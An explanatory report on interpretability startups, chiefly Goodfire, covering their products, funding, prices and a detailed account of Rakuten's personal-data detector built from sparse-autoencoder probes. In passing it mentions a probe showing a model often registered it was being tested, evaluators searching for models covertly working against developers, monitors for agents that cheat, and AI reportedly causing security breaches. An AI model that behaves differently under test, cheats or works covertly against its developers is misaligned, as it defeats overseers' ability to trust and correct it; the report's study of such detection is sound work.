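# Commercial interpretability startups and whether customers act on their findings

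## What do interpretability companies sell, and what would show that a customer acted on it?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, as opposed to testing only its outputs. Anyone who has a model can inspect every number in it, but the numbers have no labels because they were set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that researchers know exactly what a network does mathematically but not what it means. Since 2023, venture-funded companies and nonprofits have begun selling or giving away tools for working out what a model's numbers mean. Their customers develop language models, or build models for biology, medicine and materials. It is harder to establish whether those customers then do anything differently.

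### A detector for personal data

A retailer might buy a detector to keep customers' personal data from reaching the outside company that hosts its support chatbot. Some customers paste phone numbers and home addresses into the chat. Each message first goes to a small language model on the retailer's own servers, and the detector marks any text that looks like personal data. Ordinary software then blanks out that text before the message is sent to the chatbot. Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, has put a detector into production for much the same purpose, according to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of the American startup Goodfire.

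The detector works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of these numbers for each token at each layer. The digits "7946" produce different activations in a phone number than in an order number because the model combines the digits with the words before them. A rule that only matches patterns of digits doesn't take those words into account. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so an outside firm often works with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

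A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts a property of the text or of the model's behaviour. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher runs many texts about cats through the model and averages the activations, which come out at, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. This average defines a direction, and when later activations point nearly the same way, the model is probably processing something about cats. The retailer's engineers would do the same with messages in which a person has marked the phone numbers. Their probe's accuracy would depend on those messages, so if all of them came from British customers, it may miss a Brazilian number.

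Features come from a different procedure. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "a phone number", and the usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. In symbols, it approximates a list of activations *x* by a sum

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

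where each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of one feature on this particular token, and training holds nearly all the *f*s at zero. No one specifies the features in advance. The names come afterwards, often from another language model that looks for what the strongest examples have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has a page for feature 8970 of an SAE trained on layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The SAE has about 65,000 features. This one carries the label "clamping", which a small Gemini model wrote, and its dashboard draws on 16,384 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long. A buyer who relies on such a label relies on a machine's one-word summary of a sample.

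An SAE probe uses the SAE's feature activations (the *f*s) as input instead of the model's raw activations. Deng and Bissell's podcast covers cases in which SAE probes do worse than probes on raw activations, even though their inputs have already been sorted into nameable pieces. These cases include detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering chosen activations while it runs, for instance by adding a multiple of one direction *d* to *x*. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recalls the standard demonstration, in which the AI developer Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and the model brought up the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. The experiment showed that the feature helped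 cause the model's output, whereas a probe shows only that a pattern accompanies a topic. Anthropic added that a map of features did not explain all of the model's computation or by itself make the model safer.

The retailer could also have looked for personal data without a probe. It could have written search patterns for phone numbers, or used LLM-as-a-judge, which means prompting a language model to classify or grade text, to check each message. A judge model has to process every message in full, while a probe adds almost no computation if a firm already runs a model on the text. This retailer runs its small model only for the detector, so it saves less than a sales page might suggest.

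### Findings, detectors and services

Interpretability companies have three things on sale, and the word "customer" covers buyers of any of them.

A finding is a claim about what a model has learned or how it produces a behaviour, obtained by looking inside it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses an episode at OpenAI to make the pitch. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's testers had noticed before release that something felt off, and Goodfire argues that with better internal tools they might have traced the problem to a specific change in the model and repaired it. This example is hypothetical, and OpenAI was not a customer. The essay also describes a finding that Goodfire did obtain. Its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a DNA model built by the nonprofit Arc Institute. The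 result is interesting biology, but Arc could accept it without changing the model.

A detector is a probe, or something like one, that stays attached to a model and reads it while it runs.

The rest is either a platform or a research service. A platform lets the customer's own engineers inspect a model's features and use them to steer it. For *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, Goodfire trained an SAE on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, gave the features readable labels and let users change the model's output through them. It deprecated the demo and the programming interface in February 2026. In a research service, the seller's scientists study the customer's model. Goodfire's research page lists its applied work, including the Evo 2 study, and ends with an invitation to partner.

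Buying a detector is different from acting on a finding about a model. The retailer already knew that customers paste phone numbers into chat windows, so the detector gave it a filter but no new knowledge about any model. Installing the filter changes a deployment and may be well worth the money, but it is evidence that activations make a convenient input for a classifier, not that somebody looked inside a model, learned something and repaired what they saw. The same instrument can also produce a finding about a model. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic used a linear probe on its model Claude Mythos Preview to estimate how often the model registered that it was in a test, and got between 8% and 17%. That estimate bears on how far to trust Anthropic's other tests.

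### Four questions for a customer case

A documented change is one that a named customer made to a model, dataset or deployment, according to a public source. An attributable change is a documented change that the customer probably would not have made without the finding or tool. Deciding whether a seller's case study shows either kind of change requires answering four questions.

1. Did the customer change a model, a dataset or a deployment? Praise, a joint announcement or a plan to "explore" something does not count. Nor does a demonstration by the seller on a copy of the customer's model.
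2. Who says so? It may be the seller, the customer, a paper that both sides signed, or an outsider with no stake. A customer that describes its own flawed model has less reason to embellish than a company looking for its next client.
3. Did the customer pay? Free pilots and research collaborations can lead to real changes, but a customer that pays, and above all one that renews, has put a price on the result.
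4. Would a cheaper method have led to the same change? The candidates are output tests, a search through the training data, LLM-as-a-judge and, against an SAE, a plain probe on raw activations.

In a hypothetical case, an insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model to sort claims into "pay" and "investigate", then hires an interpretability firm to examine it. The firm trains a sparse autoencoder and finds a feature that is active on scanned handwritten claims and strongly pushes the model towards "investigate". The insurer's engineers find that 3,000 scanned claims in the training data came from the fraud department's archive, so they remove those claims and retrain the model.

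The insurer has changed a dataset and a model, so the case satisfies the opening question. The change is documented if the insurer's head of data describes it at a conference, since the insurer is best placed to know what it changed. A page on the firm's website about "a leading insurer" would not be enough on its own, because it doesn't name the customer. If the insurer also paid $80,000 for the study, that shows only that it hoped the study would be useful, since it signed before it knew the result. A second contract would be better evidence that the insurer found the study useful.

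The case could fail on the last question. An analyst with a spreadsheet could have found in an afternoon that 60% of scanned claims were marked "investigate", against 20% of typed ones, and traced the difference to the fraud archive. If the insurer already produced such tables, the change is documented but can't be attributed to the interpretability finding. But the database may not have recorded which claims were scans, and the feature may have picked up the small spelling errors that text-recognition software leaves behind. In that case, nobody would have known to compare the two groups. An output test checks a suspicion that someone already has, so the case for an interpretability finding is strongest when nobody had that suspicion.

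According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of 2024 and 2025, attempts to use maps of features for practical jobs, such as lie detection, generally failed to outperform simpler methods. That finding applies to the tools of the time and does not settle any particular case. Researchers outside the companies have also tightened their own standards. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team gave up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models and turned to work that it can check on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems it cares about.

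### What the public record leaves out

Interpretability companies write most of the accounts of what their customers did, and they choose which ones to write. A firm with twenty clients, three of whom changed something, can publish three truthful case studies and not mention the other seventeen clients. Published cases can therefore show that a customer has acted on a finding at least once, but not how often customers do. Nobody seems to have measured how much this selection biases the published accounts of interpretability work.

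Confidentiality, by contrast, can hide cases where customers did act. Contracts often forbid the seller to name the client or describe the work, and clients have their own reasons not to reveal that their model had a fault. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that quietly removed bad data after an audit from one that ignored the report. Silence therefore doesn't prove that a customer did nothing, though in some cases it is weak evidence of that. When a seller publishes a long account of a finding and names the customer but doesn't say what the customer did next, the most likely reason is that there was little to tell, since a change to the customer's model would have been the strongest selling point in the account.

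A seller's statements deserve more weight when they go against its interest. For example, Goodfire's staff have discussed where SAE features perform worse than plain probes, and *On Optimism for Interpretability* concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained.

### How complete a finding can be

For several years, the prevailing view was that a customer would learn little from a seller's report that a certain unit in its model detects phone numbers. Individual neurons, whose outputs are among a model's activations, seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it packs several into each. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate these concepts, but according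 to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different maps of the same model, and a feature that looked like "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to God.

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay disputing the older view, which he had helped to establish. His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars and was for years the standard case of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that foxes' faces and pointed flames also activate it, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's original function branches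 into new ones. One language neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and from there to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In passages of the essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata estimates from "preliminary audits" that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one end, positive or negative, of a neuron's range of activity. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters and leaves the details to a companion paper. The Hindustan Times reports on his work with GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret 1.7% of them, or about 5,200. Using current AI tools on a random sample of 500, he now estimates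 that about 70% have just one main meaning.

A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%, but a different standard of judgement might. Mowshowitz rightly warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two figures come from different models and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. The GPT-2 XL comparison uses the same model, but it still compares the yield of 2023's automated tools with a new judgement about what counts as one meaning. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, adds that the Qwen percentages depend on the thresholds chosen, that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, and that the work has not been peer reviewed. Cammarata's employer, which investors valued at $1.25 billion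 in February, also has an interest in the result.

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports, because he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to Cammarata, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until one notices that Italy manufactures or grows them all. The neuron may track Italy, but a clever person can find a common thread in almost any list after the fact, so the test is whether the thread predicts how the neuron responds to things not yet on the list. There is some evidence of this kind for the V-shape neuron, which according to the Hindustan Times responds to pool tables and not to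 a dobermann's face. The language-model percentages need the same check at scale, and the companion paper is the place for it.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some further support for using neurons as features. It reports that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) are as sparse a set of features as those an SAE provides. This doesn't confirm the 90% figure, because a sparse feature can still have more than one meaning. But if neurons work as well as SAE features, a customer doesn't need to pay anyone to train an SAE, and using neurons directly is another of the cheaper methods.

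Nanda's other objection, according to the Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they have the whole picture. The newspaper gives a deliberately silly example in which a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Even a perfect description of each neuron on its own would not cover these combinations.

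How much this dispute matters depends on what the customer bought. The retailer can ignore it, because it can run its phone-number detector on 10,000 labelled messages and count the misses. The insurer is more exposed. If it had weakened the scanned-claims feature instead of retraining, it would also have weakened any offshoots of that feature, and it would have needed new tests to find out what else had changed. A customer who pays to hear that a model contains no hidden rule of a certain kind is the most exposed, because that assurance covers the 2–4% that nobody has read and every combination of the rest.

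## Who are the companies and nonprofits, and where does their money come from?

Goodfire has received most of the publicly disclosed investment in interpretability startups. It raised $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026. Contrary Research, a website run by an investment firm, profiled Goodfire in August 2025 and listed three other young interpretability startups among its competitors. The best funded of the three had raised $8 million.

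| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Product | Named customers or users | Money raised | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | June 2024 | Public benefit corporation | Silico, a research platform, and research engagements; earlier, the Ember interface | Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs (Ember); Baseten and Prime Intellect (Silico) | $207 million | Sells Silico and research work; studies models inside OpenAI |
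| Tilde | 2024 | Venture-funded company | Sieve, a pipeline for controlling models with SAEs | None named | $8 million | Infrastructure for training interpretability tools more cheaply (August 2025) |
| Reticular | 2024 | Company | Tools for inspecting and steering protein models | None named | No figure given | Protein models (August 2025) |
| Wisent | 2025 | Venture-funded company | Guardrails that read and alter activations | None named | £250,000–500,000 | Guardrails (August 2025) |

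The details on Tilde, Reticular and Wisent all come from a Contrary Research profile that should be read with care, because it dates Goodfire's first partnerships to "prior to 2024", before the company existed. The table is also incomplete. It leaves out organizations including Leap Labs, Guide Labs, CTGT and Martian, which are companies in or near the field, and the research groups Timaeus and Simplex.

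The three small firms picked different niches. Tilde released Sieve a week before Goodfire launched Ember, and the two products did much the same job. Reticular trains sparse autoencoders on the model underneath ESMFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and has shown that it can steer properties such as how much of a protein's surface is exposed to water. Wisent builds filters from small sets of contrasting examples. Contrary Research describes this approach as trading depth for speed. The retailer with the phone-number problem would probably look at something like Wisent's product first, because it needs a filter rather than a full map of features.

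Nonprofits depend on grants and donations and can give their tools away. Transluce assembled WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that reliably get strange answers from language models, and Decode Research runs Neuronpedia. Free tools limit what a company can charge, since a researcher who only wants to look up a feature of an open-weight model has no reason to pay. Contrary Research counts free software from groups such as EleutherAI and the in-house teams of large AI developers among the main risks to Goodfire's business.

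### Goodfire's three rounds

Two of Goodfire's three founders came from the recruiting software startup RippleMatch. Eric Ho, now chief executive, founded it, and Dan Balsam, now chief technology officer, was its founding engineer. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Ho grew the company to more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue. Both left in 2023 because they had come to see AI risk as the most urgent problem to work on. The third founder, Tom McGrath, had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and left Google in March 2024.

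In a December 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum whose members worry about existential risks, Ho explained why he wanted a company rather than a nonprofit. He argued that for-profit organisations could grow far faster and raise money from sources other than donors, and that startups working on near-term safety would end up well placed to work on long-term risks. The argument depends on customers wanting roughly what long-term safety requires. If they mostly want cheaper filters for personal data, a company that follows its customers will develop expertise in those filters instead.

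Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some room to resist that pull. The directors of this kind of for-profit company have to balance its stated public purpose against the financial interests of its shareholders, who still expect a return.

Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, on 15 August 2024. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) promised developers tools for debugging models and for making precise edits, which she compared to brain surgery. Her announcement included praise from Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, who called Goodfire's team the best one to carry interpretability from research into practice. He was working at Goodfire by the time of its next round.

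Goodfire's Series A, led by Menlo Ventures, raised $50 million in April 2025 at a valuation that Contrary Research puts at $200 million. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors and quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November 2026 that relays the American outlet The Information. Anthropic's name therefore probably helped Goodfire more than its money did.

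In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million in a Series B led by B Capital. The round valued the company at $1.25 billion, more than six times its valuation ten months earlier. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the other investors. B Capital already owned shares from the Series A, so it had an interest in a high valuation. But the other three are not named as investors in the earlier rounds, which makes the valuation somewhat more credible.

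In the announcement, Goodfire pointed to partnerships with the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, an experiment in which it halved a language model's hallucinations, and a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. It gave no sales figures. Menlo Ventures, in explaining the earlier round, had called Goodfire's researchers the best team for the problem. Investors seem to have been betting on a group of scientists and on what they might later sell. Such bets are common, but a valuation based on one isn't evidence that customers are buying much today.

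### From Ember to Silico

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a programming interface that let outside developers send requests to models running on Goodfire's servers. At launch it offered two models, both from Meta's Llama family. Developers could search the models' SAE features and use them to steer the models or build classifiers. In one demonstration, a decision tree using three features, including "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Citing initial testing, Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting a model.

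In the launch post, Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as existing users of Ember. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Haize looks for ways to make models misbehave. Goodfire also listed better scores on safety benchmarks, new scientific knowledge and better protection of personal data as uses of Ember, but did not say which organisation had done what.

By April 2025 Goodfire was describing Ember more broadly, as a general platform for many kinds of model, and in May it released a version for painting pictures with the features of an image model. Contrary Research reported that August that hundreds of researchers used Ember and that the number of tokens it processed was nearly tripling every month. Growth that fast must have started from a low base and can't have lasted long, because tripling every month for a year would multiply usage about 530,000-fold.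 Contrary Research gave neither a starting figure nor a source for the claim.

Goodfire deprecated Ember's programming interface in February 2026, the month of its Series B, and did not mention Ember in the funding announcement. The announcement instead described a "model design environment", a platform for examining and improving models that Goodfire used in its own research and shared with customers. This became Silico, which Goodfire opened for early access in April 2026. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the product page from that spring, offered Silico on request and listed no price. It advertised an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, along with checks for problems such as undertraining. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of programming interfaces, describes the company as consolidating its earlier work into Silico.

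In an interview with Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam said that Goodfire built Silico for its own researchers and decided to sell it after seeing how much faster they worked with AI agents running the experiments. He did not present it as a replacement for a product that had failed to sell, but he acknowledged the old product's technical weakness. Users of the Ember demo had to find a "sweet spot", because weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. Balsam now attributes this to pushing activations in a straight line through regions that the model never uses. He also called steering "cheating" as a solution, since it can prove that a mechanism matters without producing a model in which the mechanism works properly.

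Goodfire therefore had a decent technical case for moving on from Ember, whatever its sales were, and Ember's prices suggest a commercial case too. According to Contrary Research, Ember charged $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger, with a cap of 50,000 tokens per minute for each organisation. A customer who ran the larger model continuously at the cap for a 30-day month would have used 2.16 billion tokens and paid about $4,100. Hardly anyone would have come near that, and even a hundred customers at full capacity would have brought in less than $5 million a year, before Goodfire paid for the computing. The reported growth, even if real, shows that researchers liked a cheap tool but not that the tool could support a company.

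The promise to customers changed less than the product did. The 2024 seed announcement offered help with debugging AI systems, and Balsam now describes Silico as "AIs that can debug other AIs". But Ember's customers were mainly people who wanted to experiment on Llama models built by someone else, while the Silico page addressed companies that train or fine-tune their own models.

Tilde also changed direction. It began with tools for controlling models, but by August 2025 it had turned to infrastructure that spreads out the cost of training interpretability tools, such as systems that collect and store activations. Contrary Research reports the change but doesn't give the company's reasons. Tilde may have found more demand among interpretability researchers than among ordinary software companies. It is just as possible that the cost of training SAEs was holding up Tilde's own work, and that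 it solved that problem first.

Some of the expertise from Apollo Research's former interpretability team moved to Goodfire. Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo and was among the first to use sparse autoencoders on language models, had joined Goodfire by its Series A. Apollo has continued with evaluations. In November 2026 it announced that a team of six would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models might covertly work against their developers. Sharkey's move is evidence of a market for interpretability researchers, who can be in short supply even when few customers buy their work.

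### Prices, and who can pay them

Silico costs an individual $1,000 a month, which buys credits to spend on the AI models that drive the agents or on graphics processors. Balsam estimated that the credits cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out at roughly $23 to $46 per experiment if a subscriber uses them all. Subscribers who bring their own computing cluster pay Goodfire nothing for computing. At launch, the company offered half price for the first two months and had a grant programme aimed at life scientists and AI safety researchers. Verdantix, a research firm, describes the individual version as macOS software and says an enterprise version runs on a customer's own infrastructure and comes with some consulting.

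Research engagements, in which Goodfire's scientists work on a large customer's model, are at the other end. The only public indication of their price comes from Labenz, who mentioned "7 figure deals with huge companies" in a question to Balsam. Balsam did not dispute the figure and said Goodfire would keep working closely with enterprise customers while also selling Silico. Neither man named a company or described a contract. The figure is plausible, since both men know the business and treated it casually, but the only source for it is an interviewer's remark.

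A funded laboratory or a startup that trains models can easily afford $12,000 a year. That is a lot of money for a student, and Silico is less accessible than Ember, where the same $1,000 a month would have bought more than 500 million tokens on the larger model and a curious person could have tried it for a few cents. The grants help some of the people who lost that option. Labenz compared the price more favorably with the $30,000 a month that a human researcher costs, based on a study in which AI did work for about 3% of what people cost. Silico would be a bargain if its agents replaced such a researcher, but many subscribers would not have hired anyone.

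A seven-figure engagement makes sense for very few buyers. The customer needs a model whose internals it can inspect, which rules out most companies that rent a chatbot from OpenAI or Google. It also needs a question about that model whose answer is worth more than a million dollars. A drug company that uses a model's predictions to choose which compounds to test might have such a question, and so might a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The $80,000 that the insurer in the earlier example paid for its study falls between the two known prices.

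Balsam told Labenz that Goodfire is "not currently making significant money" on subscriptions at their current price because long experiments use a lot of tokens. He hopes to cut the price as the agents become more efficient. The agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of each subscription presumably goes to those companies. Balsam's admission goes against Goodfire's interest, but it covers only individual subscriptions, and the enterprise work may be very profitable. A single $1 million engagement brings in as much revenue as 83 year-long subscriptions.

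Goodfire's income therefore probably depends on a small number of large contracts. In its three funding announcements, Goodfire did not disclose how many contracts it has, how much they bring in, or how many customers renew, which would be the most useful figure. Contrary Research's profile and the interview with Balsam don't include these figures either. Private companies don't have to publish them, but many startups with fast-growing sales do, so their absence is a weak sign that sales were not the most impressive thing about Goodfire.

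Estimates of market size don't show how much interpretability startups earn. Contrary Research cites about $10 billion for the "explainable AI" market in 2025, but that label also covers software that explains an ordinary credit score without looking inside a neural network. Goodfire could have a tiny share of that market or, by a strict definition, not be in it.

### The offer from OpenAI

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to IT之家's summary of the report, a senior OpenAI executive proposed to buy Goodfire for more than $5 billion or to form some other commercial tie. That price would have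 been over four times Goodfire's February valuation, and it is the highest reported for an interpretability company. The two sides did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

OpenAI's reported proposal to buy Goodfire is better evidence of demand than any funding round, because OpenAI runs models and could have used what it was trying to buy. But the account rests on unnamed sources and describes a proposal under discussion, not a signed bid. It is unclear what OpenAI wanted. To investigate a few incidents, it could have hired Goodfire for a tiny fraction of $5 billion. A purchase would have brought it the researchers and their future work, and kept both from competitors. An acquirer can pay a great deal for a research direction that has not yet changed any of its models.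 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Cammarata, whose claim that neurons are mostly clean has divided the field.

Goodfire says it stays independent for a commercial reason, which makes sense because Anthropic would hardly let a subsidiary of OpenAI examine its unreleased models, and other developers would hesitate for the same reason. But the plan only works if several of these developers buy from outside companies.

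### Partners, investors and customers

Goodfire's Series B announcement named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners and mentioned customers only as an unnamed group. Its Ember launch post likewise called Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs "early partners". "Partner" could mean that an organization pays full price, pays nothing, or receives free work in exchange for data and a joint publication.

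Some coverage does not clearly separate Goodfire's customers from its research partners. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente, a startup with a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, "one of Goodfire's first customers". Goodfire's own announcement that day described the company as a research partner, and neither account mentions a payment. Contrary Research discusses the Arc Institute under customers but calls the relationship a collaboration. Arc's co-founder, Patrick Hsu, credited Goodfire's tools in the Series A announcement with finding new biological concepts in the DNA model Evo 2. Both organisations gain if the work on Evo 2 looks important, so his praise is weaker evidence than a statement from a customer with nothing to announce.

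Goodfire named Apollo Research as a user of Ember in December 2024, and by the following April Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, worked for Goodfire. This isn't improper in a field with so few specialists. But Apollo's researchers could have built much of what Ember offered, so their interest in it is weak evidence that a bank or a hospital would want it.

Anthropic holds shares in Goodfire, supplies models that run Silico's agents and has its own large interpretability team. No public source seems to describe it as a paying customer. Contrary Research claims that Ember supported evaluations at "multiple frontier-model developers", but doesn't name them or its source. If Anthropic was one of them, the count of Goodfire's customers would include one of its investors.

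OpenAI has the most roles. It supplies models for Silico and reportedly tried to buy Goodfire. Since November 2026, Goodfire's researchers have also been studying OpenAI's models from inside, as one of four outside groups that OpenAI calls independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but thinks Goodfire's part "seems a lot like" contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the results. If he is right, OpenAI is the most prominent customer Goodfire has had. Goodfire would also have strong reasons to please OpenAI, which could give it more contracts or buy it.

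## Have customers put interpretability-based monitors into production?

At least one customer, Rakuten, has done so. It built a detector for personal data with Goodfire and installed it on the platform that runs its AI agents. Goodfire's 2025 research post, *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, gives the method and test results. It calls the detector the first known enterprise use of sparse autoencoders in a guardrail, which is software that checks what enters or leaves a language model. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* is a shorter account for prospective buyers. Goodfire has since offered a monitor for catching AI agents that cheat, a harder job in which false alarms cause far more trouble.

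### Rakuten's detector, step by step

Rakuten wanted to strip personal data from customers' messages before they reached outside model providers. The detector looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese text. It runs on every message, so it has to be fast and inexpensive to run. It also has to miss as little as possible, because leaking a home address is worse than blanking out an order number by mistake.

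Goodfire could not train on real messages because they contain the data that Rakuten was trying to protect. It used synthetic messages written by a language model instead and, without access to Rakuten's production data, had to guess what real messages would look like. The real messages turned out to vary more in format and length, and to contain a different mix of the four kinds of data.

Rakuten can't read the activations inside a provider's model, and it wants the data removed before a message reaches that model. The monitor instead uses activations from a "sidecar", a small model that runs alongside the one that answers customers. Goodfire chose Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the sidecar.

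Software splits each message into chunks of at most 128 tokens, because activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can cause a probe to make errors. It runs the chunks through Llama and copies each token's 4,096 activations at the end of layer 12. A sparse autoencoder converts these into the strengths of 32,768 features, nearly all of which are set to zero. A classifier then labels each token as a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.

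If *x* stands for the activations of one token, a plain probe feeds them straight into a classifier *c*:

*p* = *c*(*x*)

where *p* is the predicted class. An SAE probe has an extra step before the classifier:

*z* = TopK(*Wx*)

*p* = *c*′(*z*)

*W* is a table of weights from the trained SAE. Multiplying *x* by *W* gives a score for each of the 32,768 features. TopK keeps the highest scores in the chunk and sets the others to zero, and the classifier *c*′ takes the remaining scores as input. The table holds about 134 million weights, less than 2% of Llama's size, so the extra step adds little to the compute needed to run the sidecar.

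Goodfire trained both classifiers on the synthetic messages. It tried several types of classifier for each probe and kept the best, which was a random forest for the SAE features and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both methods combine many decision trees. Neither Llama nor the SAE changes during this training, so Rakuten could later add a classifier for card numbers, for example, without affecting the existing one.

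### How it compared with other detectors

Goodfire scored the detectors on whole items of personal data, using two measures that don't quite match what Rakuten needs. For an exact match, a detector has to mark every token in an item, such as an address, and no others. For a partial match, it has to mark at least half of them, under any class of personal data. If an address is ten tokens long, a detector that marks only the first six gets a partial match, though the postcode may still leak. A detector that marks all ten and the comma after them fails the exact match, though the customer's address is fully protected.

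The main results use recall, the share of items that a detector finds. The comparisons with language-model judges use F1, which also takes account of precision, the share of marked items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Goodfire tested on new synthetic messages, on a mixture that included synthetic messages designed to look more like Rakuten's, and on real messages from Rakuten. It also tried attention probes, which are a newer design that can combine information from several tokens, and DeBERTa, an older, smaller kind of language model that companies often fine-tune to classify text.

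| Detector | Model that it runs | Result compared with the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Lower recall, and much less robust on real messages |
| Attention probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Lower recall, but more robust than the plain probe |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | A considerably smaller model | Equal on exact matches, better on partial ones |
| Llama as a judge | Llama 3.1 8B | F1 of 51%, against 96% |
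| GPT-5 Mini as a judge | GPT-5 Mini | Comparable accuracy at 10 times the cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1 as a judge | Claude Opus 4.1 | Comparable accuracy at 500 times the cost |

The jump from 51% to 96% is the most striking result because both figures come from the same small model. Llama's activations contain much information about personal data that is missing from its written answers to prompts. Some of the gap may arise because exact boundaries are hard to report in writing. The comparison is less useful to a buyer, since a company that had seen a judge score 51% would not have installed it.

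The low end of the range is the better guide to what a buyer would save. If a GPT-5 Mini judge would cost $10,000 a month, the probe would cost about $1,000. The 500-fold saving applies only if the buyer would otherwise have used Claude Opus 4.1 to find phone numbers. Goodfire's customer story gives the range as 15- to 500-fold and doesn't explain the difference. The saving comes from running a small model and reading its activations, so a plain probe on the same sidecar would save about as much as an SAE probe.

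### Whether Rakuten needed a probe

DeBERTa is the most important entry in the table. Goodfire trained both it and the SAE probe on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. DeBERTa matched or beat the probe, despite being much smaller than the model the probe runs on. Goodfire published this result in its research post, against its own interest, but the customer story advertises "best-in-class recall" and does not mention DeBERTa.

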